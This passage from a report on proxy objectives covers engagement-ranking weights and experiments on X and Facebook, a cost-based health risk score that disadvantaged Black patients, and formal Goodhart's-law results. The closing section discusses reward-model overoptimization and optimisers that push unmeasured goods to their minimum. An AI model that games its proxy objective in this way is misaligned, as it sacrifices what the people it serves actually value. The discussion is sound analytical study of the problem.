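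In January 2025, Meta partly reversed course, announcing that it would rank political posts from accounts people follow more like other posts, using signals such as what each user likes and views, and would recommend more political content to users who seemed to want it. It also ended its American fact-checking partnerships and told its ranking teams to stop penalising misinformation in the United States, according to Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*. Those penalties may have been one reason the ranked feed showed less content from untrustworthy sources than the chronological feed did in 2020.

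The feed has also moved away from friends and family. *Facebook's Algorithm in 2026* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that 41% of it comes from accounts the user doesn't follow. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Facebook began letting people add or remove interests by typing requests to a chatbot. These requests show what users want more directly than their comments do, and someone tired of political arguments can ask for fewer of them. The controls help the Polish and Spanish parties less, because voters who enjoy attacks on the other side have no reason to ask for anything else.

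## Experiments on what engagement ranking adds to the feed on X

X, formerly Twitter, also ranks posts by how likely each user is to respond to them. It has published much of its formula and has let users switch to a chronological feed, so researchers could run experiments without the company's help. Its ranking showed people posts that were angrier and more hostile to political opponents than those in a chronological feed, and readers did not want more of the political ones. But a feed built from the posts they did want contained about as much hostility to political opponents.

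### The published weights

Twitter first released its ranking code in spring 2023. The code scored each post by combining predictions of about ten kinds of response. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, gives the first published weights relative to a repost. A like counted half as much as a repost, a reply 27 times as much, and a reply that the post's author then answered 75 times as much. The release left out the data and the trained models, so outsiders could see how Twitter combined its predictions but could not reproduce the predictions themselves.

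Twitter soon halved the weight of a reply to 13.5, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. Negative feedback and reports lowered a post's score, with weights of −74 and −369 respectively, according to *Twitter Ranking Factors & Process 2023* (2023). The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* welcomed the high weight on negative feedback because it lets people improve their feeds by marking what they don't want.

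In January 2026, Musk's company xAI released code for a newer system, *X For You Feed Algorithm*, in which a model based on its Grok language model makes the predictions. In July, Musk promised to publish X's whole codebase, though *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (Hutchinson, 2026) noted that Musk's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. On 13 August, X added the weights it was using, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026).

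The new model makes about sixty predictions for each post. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that walks through the code, gives a weight of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report. Each weight applies to the chance that a particular viewer will take that action, not to the number of people who already have, so rare actions need large weights to affect the score. Some users divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

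Here are two posts with invented probabilities, leaving out the other predictions:

| | Friend's garden photo | Attack on the other party |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like × 0.5 | 20% → 0.10 | 2% → 0.01 |
| Chance of a reply × 5 | 1% → 0.05 | 6% → 0.30 |
| Score | 0.15 | 0.31 |

X then multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75, which would lower the attack's score to 0.23 if it came from such an account. X also increases the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts when the viewer and the author follow each other, which would raise the photo's score to 0.30 and put it first. If the viewer follows the attacker, the attack would still rank first, 0.31 to 0.30.

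A 0.1% chance of a report would lower the attack's score by 0.234, putting it well below the photo. But someone who enjoys attacks on the other party is unlikely to report one. The negative weights therefore protect readers from posts that annoy them, but do much less to protect the people being attacked.

### Anger, hostility and what readers wanted

Smitha Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's ranking in February 2023, just before the first code release, for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten posts Twitter's ranking would have shown each user, plus the ten newest posts from accounts that user followed. Participants rated all the posts in random order, without knowing which feed each had come from.

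The next table shows how much the ranked posts differed from the chronological ones in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely ratings vary. If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 SD would mean that the average ranked post expressed more anger than about 68% of the chronological ones.

| Rating | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD |
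| Anger expressed by the author, political posts only | +0.75 SD |
| Author's hostility to political opponents | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 SD |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 SD |
| Reader's view of the other side after reading | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants to see posts like this, all posts | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants to see posts like this, political posts only | −0.18 SD |

Engagement ranking had mixed effects on users. It made them angrier but also slightly happier, and they liked its choices slightly better overall. On politics, though, they wanted the posts it picked less than the newest ones from the accounts they followed. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranking than without it, so time spent was a poor proxy for what they wanted to read about politics.

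The worse view of the other side could harm other people. But the researchers measured it right after each post, so their results do not show whether it lasted or changed how anyone treated an opponent.

They also tried ranking by *stated preference*, meaning what users say they want to see. Each post scored 1 if the reader wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. They built a new feed from the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty posts, breaking ties at random. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's.

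The new feed's drawback was that nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and readers saw fewer posts written by opponents. Compared with Twitter's ranking, the new feed did not significantly change how readers felt about either side. Someone who likes reading insults about the other party can truthfully say so in a survey. Better information about what readers want therefore corrects the proxy for their own satisfaction but does not reduce the externality.

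When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile posts instead of at random, hostility to the other side in the feed fell sharply, and readers did not see more posts from their own side. This tie-break adds a second aim to the ranking, but only where the reader has no preference between two posts.

Milli and colleagues had only about twenty posts per person, half of which Twitter had chosen for engagement. A platform could search millions of posts and might find civil ones by opponents that readers would welcome. The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline, because people had followed some of the accounts in it after the engagement ranking showed them those accounts. Participants also had to rate every post, including ones they would normally have scrolled past.

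### Moving hostile posts up or down

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested how hostile posts affect the people who see them. The paper first appeared in 2024 as *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*. The researchers wrote a browser extension that intercepted a user's feed on X and reordered the posts before the user saw them.

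A large language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. A post expressing at least four counted as hostile. Such posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw at the start, though the researchers had recruited only people whose feeds were at least 5% political.

The experiment ran for ten days in summer 2024, with three days of normal use and then a week of changed feeds. Among 727 people, half had hostile posts moved far down their feeds, which cut their exposure to those posts by 91% compared with the other half. A separate group of 529 took part in a reverse test, where the extension added hostile posts that agreed with the participant's own politics and raised exposure by 23%.

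After the week, people shown fewer hostile posts rated the other party's supporters 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, and people shown more rated them 2.5 degrees colder. Each result barely reaches statistical significance, but the two came from separate groups and point in opposite directions, as expected if the posts caused the change. Most participants (74%) noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

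Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of the long-run rise in hostility between American parties. The comparison conveys the size of the shifts but could mislead readers about how long they last, because the follow-up survey came the day after the experiment ended.

The experiment also measured harm to users. In short surveys inside the feed, people shown fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower out of 100 and their sadness about 4 points lower, while people shown more rated both higher by similar amounts. These differences were gone by the final survey. Users' feelings about the other party are closer to a measure of harm to public debate, but the experiment did not measure whether users treated opponents better.

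The extension directly changed how many hostile posts people saw, so the experiment does not show how many of them X's ranking adds. The researchers found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. This is only limited evidence that the ranking does not favour hostility itself, because the researchers could compare only posts that X had already selected. A moderate post may have needed some other attraction, such as a famous author, to be selected.

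### Seven weeks with X's own algorithm

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's real ranking in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They recruited American users through the polling company YouGov in the summer of 2023 and paid them to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the study. Before it began, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could study switching the algorithm on separately from switching it off.

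| Outcome, in percentage points | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Puts Republican policy issues first | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the results in the middle column are statistically significant, whereas none in the last column are. Sample size does not explain the difference, because the comparison for switching engagement ranking off included about three times as many people.

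The algorithm led people who switched to it to follow more conservative activists, and they kept following them. If these people had gone back to a chronological feed, it would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological one all along. Switching the algorithm off does not undo those choices. Part of the asymmetry could still come from differences between the users of the two feeds, since people have to actively choose the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but could not adjust for personality.

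The researchers also compared the content of the two feeds. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one. The share of posts from political activists was also higher in the algorithmic feed (27.3%, compared with 21.5%), while the share from news organisations was lower (11.3%, compared with 26.7%). The average post in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as the average post in the chronological feed.

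A shift in opinion is not obviously a harm. A conservative might think these users had become better informed. The study found no effect on their well-being, but it did measure an effect on public debate that most users had not asked for. The loss of more than half of the news posts is easier to call a cost, although the study did not test whether people knew less as a result.

The experiment also does not show that the engagement objective caused the political lean. Conservative activists may write posts that get more replies, or the company may have made other choices that favoured them. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content before Musk owned the company, so his preferences are at best an incomplete explanation.

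### Feeds designed to reduce hostility

A much longer experiment, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), tested five alternative ranking methods on 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer. The team designed two of the methods and chose the other three, with help from judges, from entries it had invited researchers to submit. A browser extension altered participants' feeds for up to six months around the 2024 election.

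One method moved up posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning. Another also moved down posts with insults or moral outrage. The other three each added or substituted one kind of post: news from 95 credible outlets, political posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value, or posts that contradicted stereotypes of the two parties.

Together, the five methods reduced hostility between the parties by 0.027 SD, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees out of 100. Two methods had significant effects individually. Moving constructive posts up and hostile ones down reduced hostility by 0.042 SD, and adding news reduced it by 0.044 SD. The methods had no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy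 for the other side or support for partisan violence.

These effects are small and call for caution. The researchers had planned to test ten main outcomes, and with that many tests there is a fair chance that one will pass the usual significance threshold by luck. Still, all five methods gave results in the same direction, and the finding is consistent with the earlier experiment on X.

The methods also made people's reported experience of social media slightly worse, by 0.038 SD. Most of the decline came from adding news and from the posts that contradicted stereotypes. Adding news therefore reduced hostility towards others but worsened the user's own experience, whereas ranking by stated preference pleased users but did not reduce hostility towards the other side. Stray and colleagues suspect that news can be upsetting and that the inserted posts displaced ones people valued. Moving constructive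 posts up and hostile ones down did not significantly worsen the experience.

*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* reports another experiment, on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. Researchers assigned 2,000 partisan users to one of three feeds between September and December 2024. One ranked posts by predicted engagement and another was chronological. The third limited very frequent posters, reduced toxic posts and promoted constructive ones.

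Because the researchers wrote the engagement ranking themselves, its effects could not come from an owner's political preferences. It still amplified moral, emotional and toxic content, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026). Northwestern University (2026) reports that people who used the engagement ranking came to see others in their network as more hostile to the other party, but did not post, like or share differently. The third feed cut exposure to toxic posts without making Bluesky less enjoyable.

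### Why Facebook's experiments found no change in attitudes

The 2020 election experiments on Facebook and Instagram replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for three months and found no significant effect on polarisation. The results from X contradict this finding less than they appear to.

Much of the difference comes from what the researchers measured. Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt immediately after seeing a post, and those feelings can change without shifting anyone's general attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm had no effect on polarisation or party loyalty, which matches the results of the Facebook experiments. The views it did change were about current events, such as the war in Ukraine, on which people may be less settled.

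The Facebook experiments also only switched an algorithm off, which had no effect on attitudes on X either. If Facebook's ranking had already influenced which pages and groups people followed, a chronological feed would have kept showing them posts from the same sources. This explanation is plausible but not established, because nobody has tested switching the algorithm on for Facebook users.

A chronological feed also changes several things at once. On Facebook it made feeds more civil but also more political and less trustworthy, and these changes could have offset each other. The browser extension on X hid nearly all hostile political posts and left the rest of the feed alone. Its users also saw more political content than the Facebook users did, with about a third of their posts concerning political or social issues.

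The length of the experiments explains less of the difference in results. The Facebook experiments ran longer than either experiment that changed attitudes on X, so their participants' attitudes had more time to change. A longer experiment could miss an effect that fades after a few days, but the six-month experiment still found a small effect. A study could also miss an effect as small as 0.027 SD, even with 23,000 people.

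The timing of the experiments also matters. By late 2020, Facebook had already corrected part of its formula and had emergency measures in place against harmful posts. The X experiments took place in 2023, under a new owner, and in 2024, during another election campaign. No published experiment has tested the Grok-based system that X uses now.

### What happened to time on the platform

A company that earns money from advertising will want to know whether a less hostile feed loses users' attention, and a purely chronological feed probably does. In 2020, a chronological feed substantially reduced the time people spent on Facebook. On X, people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 0.14 SD more engaged. Those who switched the other way became slightly less engaged, but the difference was not statistically significant.

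Moving hostile posts down seems to reduce engagement less. In the 2024 version of their study, Piccardi and colleagues reported no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes. But ScienceBlog's account of the published version reports that people with fewer hostile posts in their feeds spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, though they responded at a slightly higher rate to the ones they saw. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also describes a slight drop in use.

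Over six months, the five alternative rankings reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes, or about 19 seconds, on X. Only the ranking that favoured posts with appeal to both parties reduced active time on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's existing ranking is not always the best even for keeping people on the site. X might therefore gain active time by moving constructive posts up and hostile ones down, whereas Facebook would lose a little.

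The extension could rearrange only the top 30 to 50 posts that each platform had already picked, plus any posts the extension added, and it did not work on phones. A company that also stopped using engagement in the earlier stages of selection might lose more of its users' time than these figures indicate.

The benefits could also be larger if a platform used such a ranking for everyone, because politicians and publishers would then have a reason to write posts that rank well under it.

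## A health-care program that predicted spending in place of illness

Researchers studying X had to survey readers or have a language model check each post to measure what engagement ranking left out. Some American hospitals chose patients for extra care using a commercial risk score that predicted how much each patient would cost, although the hospitals' records already listed each patient's illnesses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

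### How the score chose patients

High-risk care management programs give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. Because this help is expensive, hospitals and insurers use software to decide who to offer it to. By industry estimates, such software scores roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

At the large academic hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the program. The hospital asked the primary care doctors of patients above the 55th percentile to consider enrolling them.

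The model behind the score used each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs from a year of insurance claims. It did not use race. Its label, the outcome it learned to predict, was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

Cost seemed a sensible stand-in for need because sicker people generally receive more care, insurers record spending precisely, and health has no single agreed measure. The programs also exist partly to save money. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used tools in 2016, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

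Total cost was an imperfect proxy even for potential savings. Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence that these programs work mainly by preventing sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and that they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A patient with an expensive operation already planned may have a high predicted cost that extra nursing would not reduce.

### The same score with different illnesses

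The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, subsequent care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. A developer who checked only whether the cost predictions were equally accurate for both groups would have found little wrong.

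At the same score, however, Black patients were sicker than White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

The score missed this difference because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, on average, than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot explain the gap. The researchers suggest other causes, including transport, the demands of work and child care, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. In a trial they cite, Black patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when randomly assigned a Black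 doctor. Kusner and Loftus (2020) point out in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that treatment people cannot get "is, by definition, cheaper".

Simple averages would have hidden the problem. Black patients in the sample cost more on average than White patients, $8,442 a year compared with $7,540, because they had more illnesses. But they cost less than White patients who were equally ill, a gap that health researchers had known about for at least two decades.

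### Two patients with four conditions each

Suppose a program has two places and three candidates. With good access to care, a patient with four chronic conditions costs $20,000 a year, and having one fewer condition reduces this by $1,500. Poor access reduces spending by $1,800. The $1,800 figure is close to the average gap in the study, and the other numbers are invented.

| Patient | Chronic conditions | Next year's cost | Gets a place if the label is cost | Gets a place if the label is conditions |
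|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anne, who sees her doctors regularly | 4 | $20,000 | yes | yes |
| Beth, who misses appointments because she can't leave work | 4 | $18,200 | no | yes |
| Carol, who sees her doctors regularly | 3 | $18,500 | yes | no |

Beth is as ill as Anne and more ill than Carol, but she comes last when the hospital ranks by cost. To get the same score as someone with good access, she would need

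$1,800 ÷ $1,500 = 1.2

more conditions than that person.

These costs are exactly right, so predicting spending more accurately would not help Beth and would only make the hospital more certain to choose Carol. To help Beth, the hospital has to predict something other than spending.

### What the 46.5% figure means

The study's best-known result is that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Both figures describe patients above the 97th percentile, and the second comes from a simulation. In the simulation, the researchers compared the White patient just above the cut-off with the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the cut-off were equally ill.

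The simulation shows how large the disparity was, but no hospital could expect to reach 46.5% by changing its software. The swaps used the conditions patients turned out to have, which a real model would have to predict. They also only moved places from White patients to Black patients, so a very ill White patient below the cutoff could not gain a place.

Training new models gave a more realistic estimate. The researchers built three, using the same method and leaving out race each time, and changed only the label. "Avoidable" costs are those of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the top 3% of patients under each model:

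| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. That group accounted for about a quarter less of total spending, which would matter to an insurer looking for its most expensive customers. But it accounted for almost as much of the avoidable spending, so a hospital trying to prevent emergencies would lose little. Predicting avoidable costs would be the best of the three options if avoiding those costs were the only aim, and it also selects more Black patients than predicting total costs does.

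Doctors' judgement did not make up for the use of spending as the label. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant in the study's test. Choosing those with the highest predicted number of conditions, again among patients with similar scores, would have given 26.9%.

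### Changing the label

The researchers contacted the company that made the score, and the company repeated their analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million commercially insured people. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the data, inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

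The new label included health, so some improvement on a count of illnesses was expected. The test also measured who would score highly, without tracking whether patients became healthier. But replacing one column of data changed the results so much that the label is a far more likely cause of the problem than a defect in the prediction method.

The problem was unusually easy to fix because the model's inputs already included diagnosis codes and its predictions did not have to become more accurate.

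Cost's failure as a proxy also differed from the collapse that Goodhart described, because it did not depend on anyone manipulating their spending to get a higher score. Cost would have understated Black patients' needs even if no hospital had ever used it to choose patients. Because the software relied on cost, an existing inequality in access to care affected decisions about who would get more care.

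Adding race to the inputs would have done little to fix this, because the model already predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a later guide for organisations, Obermeyer and his co-authors warn that an algorithm aimed at a biased proxy "will be biased *regardless* of the input variables you include" (quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, 2021).

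The choice of inputs can still affect how much harm a bad label does. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) trained simple and complex models to predict cost on the public version of the hospital data. When cost was the only label available, leaving out some inputs could make the tool both fairer and better at finding patients in need. For example, past bills help predict future bills partly because they reflect how easily someone can see a doctor. That information improves a forecast of spending but can worsen a ranking by illness. A developer who adds every available input to predict cost more accurately may therefore make the tool less fair and worse at finding patients in need.

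### Diagnoses also depend on access to care

A patient has to see a doctor before a condition appears in the records, so the number of recorded conditions is itself a proxy. If nobody has tested Beth's kidneys, her records may show only three conditions, and she will tie with Carol instead of ranking above her. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) suggests the number of chronic diseases as a natural alternative to cost, but notes that clinics record diagnosis codes mainly for billing and can get them wrong.

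*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that uses age, race or ethnicity, and body mass index to predict whether a doctor has diagnosed a patient with diabetes. The researchers checked its scores against a fuller measure that also counted people whose blood tests showed diabetes. The model underestimated the risk for every group, especially Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though it included race or ethnicity.

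If doctors missed more illnesses among Black patients in the 2019 study too, the true gap at the 97th percentile was larger than one condition, and the new label removed less than 84% of the real disparity. Blood tests are a partial check because they can reveal undiagnosed disease, but hospitals have results only for people who came in for a test.

A count of conditions also gives mild high blood pressure the same weight as kidney failure. Even a perfect measure of illness would not show who would benefit most from the program. Some of the sickest patients, whom hospitals assume will benefit most, may have conditions that extra nursing cannot improve, while a less ill patient might avoid a crisis with a few reminders to take his medicine. To find out, a hospital could randomly offer places to some eligible patients and compare their outcomes with those of the rest.

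### Audits since 2019

In 2019 the researchers and the company planned to build the improved measure into a future version of the product. There appears to be no public account of whether the company did so, or of how many hospitals and other vendors have since changed their labels.

Methods for finding the problem have spread more visibly. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* has users check, among other things, whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. The paper reports a pilot of the checklist on models that predict which patients will return to hospital within 30 days.

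A 2025 method called AEquity is meant to identify a biased label before a developer builds a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tested it on total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions, using a sample of 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half White. The researchers report that this sample, 3% of the available data, was enough to detect the problem with cost and help choose a fairer label. This could make the method useful to a small hospital with little data. But the problem with cost was already known, so the result is weaker evidence for the method than finding an unsuspected fault in a tool that hospitals now use would be.

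### American rules in 2026

Federal law addresses discrimination by such tools mainly through Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. According to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*, a 2024 rule under that section bars hospitals and other covered organisations from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", which include risk assessment tools. The rule also requires these organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or certain other traits, according to the text in CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*.

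Under that duty, a hospital would have had to identify the 2019 score because it used age and sex, but a search for race among the inputs would have found nothing. The general ban on discrimination applies regardless of a tool's inputs, though a hospital that never examines what the tool was trained to predict may not realise it has a problem.

A court struck down the 2024 rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025. The health department's June 2026 notice, HHS (2026), confirms that the other provisions remain in force.

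The department has meanwhile narrowed a separate protection under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans racial discrimination in programs that receive federal money. The department's regulations had also covered policies with discriminatory effects, whatever their purpose, but in July 2026 HHS ended liability for such effects. It will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* notes that individuals had been unable to sue over effects alone since a Supreme Court decision in 2001, so the change ends the department's own enforcement against them.

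This change affects cases like the cost label, where nobody appears to have intended the harm. The department argued that the old provisions encouraged "racial balancing". That objection does not apply to predicting illness instead of cost, because a model that predicts illness, like the cost model, can rank patients without using their race.

Another office in the department has withdrawn a disclosure requirement. From January 2025, certified health-record software with a predictive tool had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool, including its intended use, training data, known risks and validation, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in such software. The California Attorney General (2026)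 compared the disclosures, known as model cards, to nutrition labels.

In October 2026 the office finalised a rule that removes the requirement. It had proposed the wider package of cuts as a way to reduce costs and avoid impeding innovation. Under ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), most of the changes take effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October, and the rest on 1 January 2027.

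Disclosure alone might not have prevented the harm. The Society of Actuaries had publicly evaluated these tools by how well they predicted cost three years before the *Science* study, and hospitals kept using them. The researchers found the problem by comparing scores with illness separately for Black and White patients. A hospital with the scores, diagnoses and patients' self-reported race can run the same comparison without a model card, but it now has less legal pressure to do so.

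## When leaving a cost out does damage: the formal results

The health-care score selected the wrong patients although nobody was gaming it, and changing the label removed most of the disparity. Delivery deadlines and engagement rankings failed partly because couriers and publishers changed their behavior in response. Researchers have sorted such failures by cause and proved theorems about when an incomplete objective does serious damage. Their results also bear on which corrections are likely to work.

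### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimising a proxy can break its link to the goal. The basketball example in the table comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of AI agents.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the highest scores also picks the largest errors | A basketball team that chooses players by height alone gets some tall people who play badly |
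| Extremal | Very high scores occur in unusual conditions, where the old link fails | An empty road usually means an easy trip, but in the 2017 Los Angeles wildfires it could mean danger |
| Causal | Acting on the measure changes how it relates to the goal | A windy site becomes less windy once somebody fills it with windmills |
| Adversarial | Other people exploit the measure for their own ends | Authors rewrite their pages to resemble the ones a ranking model prefers |

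The regressional variant is the mildest. Suppose a player's score is his true ability plus a random error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. Players who score 10 points above average will then be only 5 points better than average, on average. A team that knows this can correct for it by halving each player's distance from the average score. The correction leaves the players in the same order, so the top scorer is still the best choice, though he is probably not as good as his score suggests. *Embedded Agency* points out that extremal failures are harder to anticipate, because the relationship between the measure and the goal changes sharply once the search leaves the ordinary range.

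*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a causal example from language models. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers need more words. If a scoring program learns to favour length, selecting answers by its scores produces longer answers that are no more informative.

For the adversarial variant, *CHASE* simulated what happens when authors keep adapting to a fixed ranker. One language model ranked documents in six areas, including retail, news and books. From a list of 25 features, such as word count and citation density, a statistical model then picked the five that best distinguished the top tenth. A second language model, standing in for the authors, rewrote about 29% of the remaining documents in each round to look more like the top tenth. A third language model judged quality.

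At the start, documents that resembled the winners also tended to be somewhat better. After 20 rounds this correlation had fallen in all six areas, by 0.068 on average, though it was still positive. In a control test in three areas, the model rewrote documents toward randomly chosen features instead. The correlation hardly changed in two areas and fell by about a third as much in the other, so most of the decline came from rewriting to rank higher and not from rewriting itself.

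The documents' average quality held up overall, barely changing in several areas and rising in retail. But the signal became less informative, as degree results do in Strathern's example when everyone expects an upper second. Real authors could do more damage, because the simulated ones did not plan ahead and were told to preserve the facts. A real company could also change its ranker, which *CHASE* held fixed.

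### A theorem about omitted goods

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a goal with several parts when the objective counts only some of them. Their main assumptions are:

- People value several goods, and more of any of them is always better.
- All the goods draw on a shared, limited resource, so beyond some point more of one means less of another.
- The objective counts some of the goods, ignores the rest and never changes.
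- The system keeps going until it has pushed the objective as high as it can.

Under these assumptions, if the process settles, every omitted good ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted good were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly, use the freed resource to produce more of a good in its objective, and score higher, so the process would not yet have settled.

As an example, take a town with a budget of 1. It spends *a* on faster roads and *b* on safe crossings, and its welfare is √*a* + √*b*, so the first pounds spent on either do the most good. It now spends 0.3 on each and has 0.4 unspent. The council hires a manager and judges him only by *a*. Suppose he uses the unspent money first and then raids the crossings budget:

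| Stage | Roads (*a*) | Crossings (*b*) | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| Unspent money used up | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.38 |
| Two-thirds of the crossings money taken | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.26 |
| Nearly all of it taken | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.09 |
| End | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The manager's score rises at every stage. Welfare also rises while there is spare money, then falls and ends below its starting level. An even split would have given a welfare of 1.41.

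The council could easily miss the loss, because welfare stays above its level before the manager arrived until roads take almost 99% of the budget. It would notice the loss earlier only if somebody compared each stage with the one before it.

A second theorem shows that welfare can fall without limit if two conditions hold. First, pushing any good too far in either direction must eventually make the outcome impossible or undesirable. Falling returns, as in the example, are one way this can happen. Second, at least one omitted good must be able to fall low enough. Spending on crossings cannot go below zero, so the town's welfare stops falling at 1.00. If welfare were log *a* + log *b* instead, it would fall without limit as *b* approached zero.

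Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also apply their model to a recommender system. The designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best total is 20, with each good at 5. If the objective counts only revenue and engagement quality, and no good can go below zero, those two end at about 7.1 each and the others at zero, for a total of 14.1. Counting a different pair of goods would not help, because the two left out would then fall to zero.

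### When the theorem does not apply

The theorem assumes that the goods compete, but sometimes the omitted good rises with the proxy. A car that spends less time in queues usually burns less fuel, so an app that minimizes only travel time can also cut emissions, as happened in Google's simulation of Salt Lake City. This link may hold only up to a point. In the simulation of Rome's heavy traffic, most of the apps reduced emissions as more drivers began using them, but emissions rose again as use spread further.

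An error in the proxy may also be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy that overstates every option by the same amount. The ranking doesn't change, so choosing the highest score still picks the best option. If a navigation app added two minutes to every route's estimated time, it would still recommend the same routes.

The optimiser may also be too weak, or have too few options, to reach the stage where welfare falls. If the manager's term ended when he had used up the unspent money, the town would be better off for having hired him.

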